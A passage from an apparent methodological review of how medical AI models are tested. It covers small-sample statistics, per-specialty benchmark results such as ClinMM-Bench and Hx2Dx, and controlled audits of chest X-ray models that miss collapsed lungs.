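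Testers also don't know S before the test. They usually estimate it from a small first batch, and if the model gets the first three rare cases right, the estimated spread is zero and the formula assigns that category no more cases. In one image-recognition example in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Neyman allocation took too few cases from a group whose scores in fact varied considerably. Morikawa and colleagues found that simple versions of the method could do more than ten times worse when the first batch was small. Their version avoids most of this loss by allowing for uncertainty about S. A minimum number of cases for each critical category is a cruder safeguard, but it also protects the estimates for those categories.

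### Failures that appear by chance

Small categories can also make a good model look bad. If a model has a true recall of 95% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 10 test cases, the chance that a particular category scores 8 out of 10 or lower is 8.6%. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores that low is 1 − 0.914²⁰, or about 83%. A report on this model would very probably include a "weak" specialty at 80% or below, which a journalist or a rival company could present as a real weakness.

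The usual remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons. Bonferroni's method divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with 20 categories a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0025 instead of 0.05. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Sutariya and Petersen use Holm's method, and *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses Bonferroni's.

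Both works also limit the number of tests by comparing each group with patients outside it, rather than with every other group separately. For 20 categories, that means 20 comparisons instead of 190.

Correction makes real failures harder to detect. If the standard is a recall of 95%, a category with 10 cases fails without correction if the model finds 7 or fewer, and with Bonferroni correction if it finds 6 or fewer. A category whose true recall is 70% would then fail 35% of the time instead of 62%. One with a true recall of 30%, about as low as model A's, would still fail 99% of the time. Ten cases with correction are therefore enough to detect a recall as low as 30%, but will usually miss a recall of 70%, which is a serious weakness when the condition is deadly.

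For critical categories, it is better to use the first test to flag possible failures and then check the flagged categories on new cases. The first test can flag a category on weak evidence, because a false alarm only leads to a second test, while a missed failure may endanger patients. Suppose a model detects 8 of 10 cases in a category, and the tester then collects 60 new ones. A model with a true recall of 95% would detect about 57 of them, and one with a true recall of 70% about 42, so the second test would almost always distinguish the two.

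The original ten cases should stay out of the second count, because the tester chose the category for its low score on them. Sutariya and Petersen warn against a related mistake, which is to pick out the groups that seem bad in the results and then test those same results for significance. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), on models that predict clinical risk, likewise recommends checking suspicious groups on independent data. It notes that estimates for small groups are less likely to hold up in that check.

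### Many answers from few cases

All the calculations so far assume that cases are independent. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few cases and then varying the patient's sex or race, or the wording of the case, which produces many answers with little extra work. A model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong for the same reason.

The design effect measures how much information is lost by testing variants of the same case instead of independent cases. If each case has m variants, it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between answers to variants of the same case (0 if the answers are unrelated, 1 if they always agree). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

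*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's widely reported 51.6% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from 64 answers to four vignettes, each in 16 variants. Assuming a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between answers to variants of the same vignette, the design effect is 8.5, so the 64 answers carry about as much information as 7.5 independent cases. The Wilson interval then widens from 40–63% to roughly 22–80%. Adding another 16 variants of each vignette would raise the effective number of cases only to 7.8, while adding four new vignettes with 16 variants each would raise it to about 15.

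The effective number of test cases may be even lower than four, because the vignettes cover only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each with and without test results. There is also some direct evidence that errors cluster by vignette. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the four vignettes to six other models, eight of the 48 answers under-triaged the patient, and all eight were for the same asthma vignette.

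In practice, ρ varies widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it on non-medical tests. For school maths problems made from templates, ρ was about 0.74. A model's score on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template tests contained the true score only about half the time. For programming tasks grouped by the software project they came from, ρ was about 0.04. Variants of one vignette probably have a ρ closer to that of the maths problems, because they share nearly all their clinical content.

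A common fix is to calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole cases, with all their answers, from the test set. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a test of triage advice to patients, does this for 269 rounds of dialogue from 123 cases. It also treats results for separate clinical areas as descriptive only, because some areas have few cases.

Redrawing works less well with few cases. With ten templates, Qiu found that such intervals contained the true value 85% of the time instead of 95%, and four vignettes would presumably do worse. Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from earlier results or from a separate pilot with at least 15 sources, then widen the interval by the square root of the design effect. The estimate may not carry over from one model to another, and a triage tester may not have 15 vignettes for a pilot. In that case, it is more honest to report the result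 for each vignette than a percentage out of 64.

### Borrowing information from other categories

When testers can't get more cases for a small category, they can use results from other categories to steady its estimate. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that the power to detect differences between clinical models falls sharply as groups get narrower. It suggests larger samples or shrinkage, which moves uncertain estimates towards a more stable value. Partial pooling, a form of shrinkage, moves each category's score towards the average of all categories, and moves it further when the category has fewer cases.

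A simple version starts with a prior, which describes what recall we expect before seeing the category's results. A Beta(9,1) prior has the same effect as adding ten imaginary cases, nine of which the model found. The estimated recall after testing is then (9 + cases found) ÷ (10 + cases tested). This prior would be reasonable if the model's recall in its other categories was around 90%.

| Cases found | Raw recall | Estimate with the Beta(9,1) prior |
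|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 85% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 40% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 45% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 69% |

The top two rows show why statisticians like the method, which reduces the lucky and unlucky extremes that cause false alarms among 20 small categories. It does serious harm in the bottom row, where the model has found none of three patients but its estimated recall is still 69%, because ten imaginary cases outweigh three real ones. The same calculation gives a probability of less than 0.2% that true recall is below 30%. With a uniform prior, which treats every recall from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start, that probability is 76%.

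The harm comes from pooling's assumption that categories resemble one another. That assumption is often reasonable, but the purpose of testing a rare critical category is to find out whether it is an exception, and pooling has the strongest effect on categories with the fewest test cases. Such exceptions occur in real models, as MedGemma's low recall for collapsed lungs showed.

Statisticians disagree about how much prior information to use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors, so that the test results alone determine the error bars. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use everything they know when estimating the probability of an event nobody has yet observed, and points out that different "uninformative" priors can give conflicting advice. This argument is convincing when the prior knowledge concerns the category itself, such as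 an earlier version's results on the same condition, but much weaker when the knowledge is that the model does well on other diseases.

Testers who pool results can make them less misleading by reporting the raw count and the unpooled interval beside each pooled estimate. For the category in the bottom row, these are 0 of 3 and 0% to 71%. A doctor who saw both would be unlikely to rely on the 69% estimate.

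## Benchmarks that give a score for each specialty

A few benchmarks publish a score for every specialty, so readers can see more than the overall average. One of the most detailed is ClinMM-Bench, from July 2026. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* reports the benchmark's results for 15 models (counting two settings of GPT-5 separately), the newest from late 2025. The 1,089 cases, with 3,760 images, come from published case reports. Two language models compare each diagnosis with the published one and mark it 0 for wrong, 1 for partly right or 2 for right, and the score is the mean of their marks. The table averages the results over all 15 models.

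| Specialty | Cases | Mean score out of 2 (95% interval) | Fully right | Entirely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 98 | 0.95 (0.88–1.02) | 17% | 21% |
| Ophthalmology | 60 | 0.93 (0.80–1.07) | 21% | 29% |
| Emergency medicine | 23 | 0.84 (0.68–1.01) | 13% | 26% |
| Nephrology (kidneys) | 29 | 0.81 (0.67–0.95) | 9% | 26% |
| Dermatology | 63 | 0.76 (0.64–0.88) | 15% | 38% |
| Oncology | 114 | 0.70 (0.63–0.77) | 10% | 39% |
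| Internal medicine | 23 | 0.67 (0.49–0.85) | 14% | 46% |
| Radiology | 679 | 0.65 (0.61–0.68) | 11% | 44% |

The case-weighted mean of these scores is 0.71 and the category-weighted mean is 0.79. Radiology accounts for the difference, because it has 62% of the cases and the lowest score. The other seven specialties have a case-weighted mean of 0.82.

Emergency medicine barely affects the case-weighted mean. If every model had scored zero on all 23 emergency cases, that mean would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.69, while the category-weighted mean would have fallen from 0.79 to 0.68.

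### The weakest specialty depends on the measure

Radiology has the lowest mean score, nephrology has the fewest fully correct answers, and internal medicine has the most entirely wrong ones. Nephrology ranks fourth by mean score only because 65% of its answers earned partial credit. A partly correct answer may be enough to refer a patient to a kidney specialist but not to choose a treatment, so the measure that matters depends on how the hospital will use the model.

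The order of specialties also changes from model to model. GPT-5 at its higher setting had the best overall score, 1.14, and gave a fully correct diagnosis in 34% of cases. Its weakest specialty was nephrology (0.97), and radiology (1.10) came sixth of eight. Gemini 3 Pro's weakest was oncology. A hospital considering either model would learn little from a 15-model average, since eleven of the 15 are weaker open models.

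Some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5's interval in nephrology, which has 29 cases, runs from 0.72 to 1.21 and includes its scores in four other specialties. The gap between neurology and radiology in the 15-model average is much less likely to be due to chance, because both specialties have many cases and their intervals are far apart.

### Newer models and text-only cases

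*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in November 2026, including the recent GPT-6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash, on 1,000 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It then questions a simulated patient and requests tests. If the real doctors ordered a test, the model receives the original results and images. It must give a diagnosis after at most 50 questions and requests. A partly right diagnosis counts as a success, on the grounds that it still points to the right specialist and the right next tests.

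On average, the models succeeded in 37% of all cases but in only 26.9% of the 55 pulmonology cases, the lowest rate among the 16 specialties with at least ten cases. Rates were also low in surgery (29.0% of 28 cases), dermatology (31.6% of 17) and rheumatology (32.5% of 79). They were highest in obstetrics and gynaecology (58.0% of 17), endocrinology (51.6% of 35) and psychiatry (51.3% of 18).

The pulmonology result is less certain than it looks. Seven models answered 55 cases each, giving 385 answers, but models often fail on the same case. If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 23% to 32%. If the seven models always succeeded or failed together, it would run from 17% to 40%, which includes the overall mean. The right interval is somewhere in between, and one of the 16 specialties would come last even if all were equally hard. Still, pulmonology was the only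 specialty in which six of the seven models scored below 35%. The best model, GLM 5.3 Flash, scored above 42% in every specialty, so a hospital using it would have less reason to worry about lung cases in particular.

Specialty gaps also appear when there are no images. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) built *LiveMedBench* from 2,756 cases in 38 specialties, which they collected from online medical forums, discarding every discussion that needed an image. They turned the advice of verified doctors into checklists and used them to score 38 models. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored highest, at 39.2%. Models did consistently better in gastroenterology and emergency medicine than in dentistry and oral surgery, pediatric surgery, or allergy and immunology.

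These rankings are hard to compare because the benchmarks use different specialties, tasks and scoring rules. Models did fairly well on emergency medicine in both ClinMM-Bench and LiveMedBench, but ClinMM-Bench has no category for pulmonology or children's surgery.

### Rare diseases are not always harder

Wu, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that models did better on rare diseases than on common ones in teaching cases, even though the models had presumably seen fewer examples of rare diseases. Their test, RadM-Bench, has 360 cases from Eurorad, a public collection for teaching radiology, and 360 from routine work at a Chinese hospital. Two radiologists marked the answers of ten models from 2024 and 2025 on a scale from 0 to 3, giving more credit when the model ranked the right diagnosis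 higher.

| | Teaching cases | Hospital cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of rare disease | 164 of 360 | 31 of 360 |
| Models that did better on rare diseases, given the history alone | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Models that did better on rare diseases, given history and selected images | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on rare diseases and 0.37 on common ones when given only the teaching histories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.32 on rare diseases and 0.56 on common ones when given only the hospital histories. When Gemini also received images, its score was higher on rare diseases (1.20) than on common ones (0.76).

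The reversal on hospital cases is weak evidence, mainly because it rests on 31 patients. The 95% interval for o3 on all 360 hospital histories was about ±0.1. If scores on the rare cases vary as much, the interval for 31 cases would be about ±0.3, wider than Gemini's gap of 0.24. All ten models were also tested on the same 31 cases, so a few odd ones could have lowered several models' scores together. The researchers also defined "rare" differently for the two sets, using an American list of rare diseases for the teaching cases and an official Chinese list for the hospital cases.

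The teaching cases show that models don't always do worse on rare diseases. Models learn from published material, where a rare disease can appear often because doctors like to publish unusual cases and teachers choose clear examples of them. The models may also have been trained on some of these teaching cases, which have been accumulating online since 1999, but RadM-Bench did not test for that. Models could still do worse on diseases that are rare both among patients and in print, and on atypical cases of well-described diseases.

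Language seems unlikely to explain why some models scored lower on the hospital cases. All ten models did worse when given English translations of the Chinese histories, though details lost in translation may account for part of that drop.

Rarity is therefore a good reason to test a category, but it predicts the result poorly. Neither set of cases separates rare diseases that need urgent care from those that can wait.

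### Why some specialties score lower

The usual explanations for performance gaps between specialties are scarce training data, harder images, harder questions and unreliable labels. A tester can separate their effects only by changing one while keeping the others fixed, but most specialty scores come from tests that change all of them at once.

Yan and colleagues think scarce training data is the most likely reason for low scores in fields such as children's surgery. They did not test this directly, and some of their other results count against it. They had GPT-4.1 sort the 100 worst answers from each of several leading models by cause. Missing knowledge accounted for at most about 8%, while failure to consider the patient's particular situation accounted for 35% to 48%.

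One direct test of the training-data explanation is to give a model the missing knowledge and see whether it improves. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 639 text questions based on reports of unusual cases. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly on its own and up to about 82% with case reports retrieved from a large collection. The collection included the reports used to write the questions, so the gain would probably be smaller for a truly new patient. Models also made many errors when given exactly the right report, often by recommending extra steps instead of the one the question asked for.

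Extra medical training has more mixed results. In ClinMM-Bench, the small version of MedGemma scored 0.24 points higher in nephrology than the general model it came from, while the large version scored 0.02 points lower than its general counterpart. Both results are weak evidence about the specialty because they come from only 29 cases, but they show that more medical data does not necessarily close a gap.

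LiveMedBench found gaps between specialties without using images, so harder images can't explain every gap, though they do make diagnosis harder. RadM-Bench gave models either a few images selected by a radiologist or the full scan of the same patient. All eight models that could process the most complete version of the full scan did 5% to 31% worse with it than with the selected images. The patient and history stayed the same, so the loss must come from how the models handled the images. Video compression may explain part of it, but the researchers think the models mainly failed to find the important slices. ClinMM-Bench and Hx2Dx use published case reports, which usually print images that a doctor has already selected, so models have to do little of this searching.

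Score gaps between specialties may reflect harder questions in some of them, and this explanation is the most difficult to rule out. The lung cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, for example, may be harder than the psychiatric ones for doctors as well as models. Having doctors diagnose the same cases would show whether they struggle in the same specialties, but the main results of ClinMM-Bench, Hx2Dx and LiveMedBench compare models only with one another.

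Ravenda and colleagues separated gathering evidence from interpreting it. When models received the complete case instead of having to ask for it, GPT-6 Luna's success rate rose from 47.4% to 83.9%, and every other model improved too. In another experiment, all the models made a diagnosis from the questions GLM 5.3 Flash had asked and the answers it had received. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 32.5 percentage points to 11.4, so much of the difference between models comes from what they ask.

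The same may be true of the difference between specialties. Ravenda and colleagues point out that the decisive evidence in lung medicine often lies in scans, breathing tests and exposures at work, which a model must request. That is plausible, but their two experiments pool all specialties. Repeating them on the 55 lung cases would show whether the model does as well in pulmonology as in other specialties when it has the full record. If it still did worse, the more likely causes would be the images, the model's knowledge or the difficulty of the cases.

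Mislabelled specialties and grading errors can also distort the scores. ClinMM-Bench selected cases by searching each report's title or abstract for the specialty's name, so a report about a brain tumour could count as radiology or neurology depending on the wording. In Hx2Dx, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite assigned each case to one specialty and graded the diagnoses from the seven models tested, including its own.

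Automatic marking may be less reliable in some specialties than in others. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models agreed with three general practitioners on which of two answers to a question about medical images was better. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors 76.0% of the time in gastroenterology but only 58.5% in ear, nose and throat medicine. Guessing would give about 50% in either specialty. Newer models are probably better judges. Specialists would still need to re-mark a sample of answers in each specialty to be sure that a low score reflects the model being tested and not its marker.

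### From a diagnosis score to a triage decision

Every patient in a published case report has a diagnosis to find, whereas many people in a waiting room have a minor complaint or nothing seriously wrong. A benchmark that leaves out such people can't measure how often a model would send someone to the emergency department unnecessarily.

Ravenda and colleagues also excluded some of the sickest patients. Their simulated patient has to answer questions, so they left out anyone who could not speak to the doctor, such as people in a coma or on a breathing tube. In ClinMM-Bench, the language model that converted the case reports had instructions to list which physical examinations the doctors performed but not what they found. The model being tested may therefore never be given signs that a triage nurse would notice at once.

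A diagnosis score also treats errors with very different consequences alike. In one ClinMM-Bench case, a model mistook a benign nail tumour for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. In another, it mistook harmless gas in the bowel for a severe infection of the gallbladder. Both errors would probably have led to faster care. A model that mistook a melanoma for a benign tumour would also get a low mark, but the patient could die because of the delay in treatment.

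A model can also recognise the danger but give the wrong advice, as ChatGPT Health did in the asthma case Mount Sinai described. LiveMedBench comes closer to testing this, because its checklists cover advice as well as diagnosis. But only 3.3% of its cases, or about 91, are mainly about whether to send someone to emergency care. Across 38 specialties, that is between two and three cases each on average.

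A specialty score is an average over conditions. GPT-5 at its higher setting gave an entirely wrong diagnosis in only two of ClinMM-Bench's 23 emergency medicine cases, its lowest share in any specialty. But 23 cases can cover only a small part of emergency medicine, and many dangerous conditions will appear once or not at all.

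## Controlled tests of single findings and rare cases

A controlled test avoids the main weakness of specialty scores by varying one thing and holding the others fixed. In Kale and Bajwa's November 2026 chest X-ray audit, two models missed every collapsed lung, while two others found many of them in the same images.

### Seven findings in equal numbers

Kale and Bajwa combined two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (finding present or absent), which gives 84 groups, and drew 72 X-rays for each group. The resulting 6,048 questions cover 4,054 patients. Since every group is the same size, a model can't do better on women just because the women in the test have conditions that are easier to spot. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no gap by sex or age. The test was large enough to detect a gap of about five percentage points.

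The test covered five openly available models. MedVLM-R1 answered no to almost 99% of the questions, so the comparison by finding includes only the other four. Each recall in the table is based on 432 X-rays that show the finding.

| Finding | MedGemma | Lingshu | HuatuoGPT-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (part of a lung has lost its air) | 95% | 63% | 48% | 2% |
| Enlarged heart | 74% | 51% | 12% | 29% |
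| Fluid around the lung | 79% | 70% | 1% | 0% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 60% | 59% | 64% | 40% |
| Mass | 46% | 62% | 1% | 3% |
| Nodule (a small round spot) | 43% | 54% | under 1% | 1% |
| Collapsed lung | 38% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

By the rule of three, a model that finds 0 of 432 cases would probably find fewer than 1% of similar ones.

High recall can also hide a failure. HuatuoGPT-Vision's 48% recall on atelectasis is no better than guessing, because it flagged about the same share of X-rays without the finding. MedGemma found 95% of atelectasis cases but also flagged 68% of the patients who did not have it (32% specificity).

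Half of the X-rays in the atelectasis test show the condition, and about 58% of the X-rays MedGemma flagged did. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had atelectasis, MedGemma would flag 95 of them and about 615 of the other 900, so only 13% of the patients it flagged would have the condition. Lingshu was the only model with a balanced accuracy above 59% on all seven findings.

The audit leaves out the rarest conditions in the collection because, as with pneumonia, there were too few X-rays to fill every group.

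### Ruling out other explanations

A recall of zero is so extreme that a fault in the test seems likely. Kale and Bajwa checked for several faults, and the table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL.

| Possible explanation | Check | Collapsed lungs found |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the question | Four different prompts | 0 of 1,728 |
| Shrinking the image hid the edge of the lung | Full resolution | 0 of 100 |
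| Other findings on the same X-ray interfered | X-rays with no other labelled finding | 0 of 210 |
| Wrong labels | A second collection, with outlines drawn by radiologists | 0 of 432 |
| The model was too small | A version with ten times as many parameters | 19 of 432 (4%) |

HuatuoGPT-Vision did almost as badly. When the prompt required a one-word answer, its recall rose to 79% for nodules and 69% for fluid around the lung, but only to 6% for collapsed lungs. The model can therefore answer yes under a different prompt, but its false alarms for nodules and fluid rose by about as much as its recall, so the higher recall does not show that it could detect them.

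The second collection matters most, because the labels in the first came from software that read radiology reports, and some of its collapsed lungs had already been drained. Report-based labels are also noisy. In *CheXthought* (2026), doctors who independently read X-rays from another large collection mentioned a collapsed lung in only 55% of the cases where the original report recorded one, compared with 83% for fluid around the lung. A model's recall on such labels therefore partly measures how well two readers agree.

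With the radiologists' outlines, Lingshu's recall rose to 86%, but it also falsely flagged 25% of the other X-rays. MedGemma's recall was 47%. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL still found none of the collapsed lungs, not even the 144 largest, so noisy labels can't explain their failure.

Neither larger size nor medical training reliably improved detection. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma found 57% of the collapsed lungs in the first collection, compared with 38% for the smaller version, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL found 4%. Lingshu and HuatuoGPT-Vision are both medical versions of the same Qwen2.5-VL model, but one found two-thirds of the cases and the other found none. A buyer therefore can't assume that a medically trained model will detect a particular emergency.

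### Confidence and internal signals

Kale and Bajwa compared the probabilities that models assigned to "Yes" and "No" before printing their first word. On X-rays with a collapsed lung, Qwen2.5-VL gave "Yes" an average probability of 2.6%, its lowest for any of the seven findings. HuatuoGPT-Vision averaged 25% and Lingshu 72%.

Qwen2.5-VL's average confidence in its answers about collapsed lungs was 98%, but half of those answers were wrong. A hospital that asked doctors to review only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss most of these errors.

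The models' probabilities distinguished X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without slightly better than chance. Given one random X-ray of each kind, Qwen2.5-VL assigned a higher probability of "Yes" to the one with the collapsed lung 59% of the time, and HuatuoGPT-Vision did so 64% of the time; chance would give 50%. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the failure lies in the threshold between yes and no, but moving the threshold would help only slightly. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is about 56% for Qwen2.5-VL and 60% for HuatuoGPT-Vision.

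They also looked for information that never reached the answer. A model processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers, here to predict whether the X-ray shows a collapsed lung. On the second collection, a probe on the last layer ranked such pairs correctly 72% of the time for Qwen2.5-VL and 75% for HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 85% for Lingshu and 89% for MedGemma. In the first collection, the signal in the two failing models was strongest in the early layers and weakened towards the output. Kale and Bajwa describe this information as represented inside the model but suppressed at the output.

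Probe results are limited evidence. Researchers train a probe on the correct answers, so it can pick up patterns that the model never uses. It may also detect something that accompanies the condition instead of the condition itself. In the first collection, the probe for Lingshu ranked 79% of pairs correctly, but only 60% when the collapsed-lung cases were limited to the 92 X-rays without a visible chest drain. The radiologists' outlines make the labels in the second collection more reliable, but an X-ray can show both a drain and a lung that is still partly collapsed.

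Stronger evidence would come from changing a model and checking whether its answers improve. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) did this with a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B. Gurram used editing software to erase lesions from several kinds of medical image, and made comparison images by editing only a ring around each intact lesion. A probe on the original model classified the lesion as absent at least 55 percentage points more often when it was erased than when it was intact. The model's own answers differed by only 2 points. After training on edited images, they differed by 65 points, about as much as a probe could achieve.

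So that model already contained the information, and training brought it into the answers. But this result pools several types of lesion, and the trained model failed on collapsed lungs.

### Does the answer depend on the image?

Gu and colleagues removed the image to test how well a model performs on text alone. Kale and Bajwa instead replaced each X-ray with one taken from the same direction, but from another patient with the opposite label. A model that relies on the image should usually change its answer after this swap. They also made slight changes that should not affect the answer, such as rotating the image by two degrees, and subtracted the share of answers that changed after these edits from the share that changed after the swap. The difference was 46 percentage points for Lingshu and 42 for MedGemma, but 9 for HuatuoGPT-Vision and 8 for Qwen2.5-VL.

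Swapping in another patient's image can overstate how well a model detects the finding itself, because the other patient may also be older, heavier or connected to more equipment, and any of these could change the answer. Gurram makes this objection to whole-image swaps in general. Erasing only the lesion and comparing the result with an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image avoids the problem.

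Gurram's test was run on 31 October 2026 on nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions. They also reported lesions on 9% to 31% of unedited images that had none.

The figures for erased lesions need a large correction, because the erasing often failed. Two trainee doctors, who did not know which images were edited, still reported the finding in 55% of their readings of erased images. Their rate fell to about the level for healthy images only in colonoscopy, where the comparison used just six erased images. The commercial models reported 96% of the polyps in unedited colonoscopy images, and reported a polyp in 45% of the 83 images edited to erase one. So they respond to the polyp, but a question that mentions a polyp also seems to make them more likely to answer yes. This bias is the opposite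 of Qwen2.5-VL's error on collapsed lungs, and it would raise a model's score in an audit that measured only recall.

### Newer models and collapsed lungs

Most of the models in Kale and Bajwa's audit are small and none is among the newest, so their failures may not apply to the products that patients use in late 2026. Few results for individual findings exist yet for those products. Gemini 4 Argon found 69% of the 42 collapsed lungs in Gurram's data (95% interval 54% to 81%), which is far better than zero but still leaves nearly one in three undetected.

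ChatGPT-5 missed even more in children. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 190 children's X-rays with a collapsed lung and 190 normal ones. Across three prompts, recall was 57% to 61% and specificity was 96% to 98%. Results did not differ significantly when the test was repeated two months later with version 5.2. The comparison X-rays were all normal, so specificity would probably be lower in an emergency department, which also sees children with pneumonia and other lung disease.

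Recall depended heavily on the size of the air gap. Under an American definition, which measures the gap at the top of the lung, ChatGPT-5 found 75% to 79% of large collapses but only 18% to 22% of small ones. Under a British definition, which measures it at mid-lung, it found 41% to 46% of small ones. The X-rays and answers were the same under both definitions, so any report of recall for "small" cases also has to give the definition.

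*New frontiers in radiologic interpretation* found a similar effect in GPT-4o, an older model. Among patients over 12, the model recognised 82% of large collapses and 42% of small ones. But all 172 patients in the study had a collapsed lung, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

General models can also lag behind specialised ones. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) found that GPT-5's accuracy on one collection of mammograms was 64.5% for masses, 52.5% for distorted tissue and 52.8% for cancer. Mammo-CLIP, a model built for mammograms, had a reported accuracy of 82.3% for cancer.

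MedScope-4B, the model Gurram trained, had the highest overall score of 16 models on the main test, which covered five types of imaging, but it found none of the 48 collapsed lungs in a separate set of X-rays. The first stage of its training had included only four images of a collapsed lung. An intermediate version still found 40% of the cases when given full-resolution images, but the last stage of training removed that ability. The development process could not have caught this failure, because the images used to choose the final version included no collapsed lungs.

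Gurram then repeated the training with 300 more patients from a collection of collapsed-lung X-rays. The new model found 53 of 100 cases in patients it had not been trained on and raised 5 false alarms on 100 healthy patients. This is direct evidence that scarce training data can cause such a failure, though it comes from a single training run. The new model's overall score on the main test was about the same as that of the earlier model, which had found none of the cases, so the overall score can hide this kind of failure.

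### Unusual anatomy

The rarest conditions have too few images for a test with hundreds of cases per finding. A smaller test can pair each unusual image with an ordinary one and use the same question for both. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) did this with 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, using simple questions such as how many kidneys the image shows or which side the heart is on.

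| | Typical anatomy | Unusual anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Three medical students | 91% | 83% |
| Ten models in the main comparison | 73% | 34% |
| All 25 models | 71% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 44% |

The students had little radiology experience, so the unusual images can't have been very hard to read. The models mostly gave the answer that would be right for a typical patient. When a patient's two kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" in 96% of cases.

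GPT-5 got every image wrong for 16 of the 34 variants. Each variant has only about three images on average, so a score of zero on one variant means little. But when Mayer and colleagues gave every variant equal weight, GPT-5's gap between typical and unusual anatomy grew from 36 to 46 percentage points, which suggests that the average over images understated the gap.

In the Qwen3-VL family, accuracy on images of typical anatomy rose from 71% for the smallest model to 78% for the largest, but accuracy on images of unusual anatomy rose only from 25% to 26%. Telling models to expect rare anatomy raised accuracy by 4 to 14 points for seven of the eight models and lowered it by 6 points for the other. When the models could answer "unsure", they did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images.

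In RadM-Bench's teaching cases, by contrast, models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. The two tests probably measure different things. A rare disease may have a striking appearance that published cases describe in detail, whereas Mayer and colleagues chose questions whose usual answer is wrong.

Most of the variants are rare but not critical. An extra finger is seldom an emergency, although a surgeon needs to know if a patient has only one kidney. Mayer and colleagues therefore also wrote a small set of questions about what a doctor should do next. On these questions, the three models they tested did better on unusual anatomy than on typical anatomy. The models tended to choose the more cautious option, which was right for the unusual patients and wrong for the others, and their overall accuracy was close to that of a rule that ignores the image. A triage model could likewise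 be right by chance when it sends a patient to hospital for no good reason.

### More conditions, less control

Large benchmarks of rare or specialised cases cover many more conditions, but they usually lack the matching. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,756 questions with 7,958 images from published reports on 403 rare diseases, and tests 23 models on four tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the models.

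| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | MedGemma (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75.9 | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| Treatment plan | 49.2 | 34.2 | 15.4 |
| Relating different types of image | 70.8 | 41.9 | 27.3 |
| Suggesting the next tests | 77.9 | 80.6 | 56.0 |

Each task has its own marking scheme, so a score of 49 on one may be as good as 70 on another. This makes it uncertain whether treatment planning is the hardest task, as Ning and colleagues claim. Comparing models within a task is safer. Claude Haiku 4.5 did poorly at diagnosis but better than GPT-5 at suggesting tests. This is encouraging for triage, because ordering the right scan can save a patient even when the model's first guess is wrong.

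GPT-5.1 wrote the questions and reference answers for *MMRareBench*, which may favour the closely related GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-235B marked the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. The benchmark has no matched set of common diseases, so it can't show that rarity lowers the scores. It also has only about four questions per disease, too few to show which diseases a model misses.

*EyeVQA* (Shao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used expert labels from 21 collections of eye images to build 20,000 questions and avoid model-written answers. The best of 14 models, Intern-S2-Preview-397B, scored 62.8 out of 100. Its scores ranged from 57.9 for glaucoma to 73.4 for diseases of the macula, the centre of the retina. The small MedGemma model's scores varied much more, from 30.1 for the "other" group to 62.5 for diabetic eye disease.

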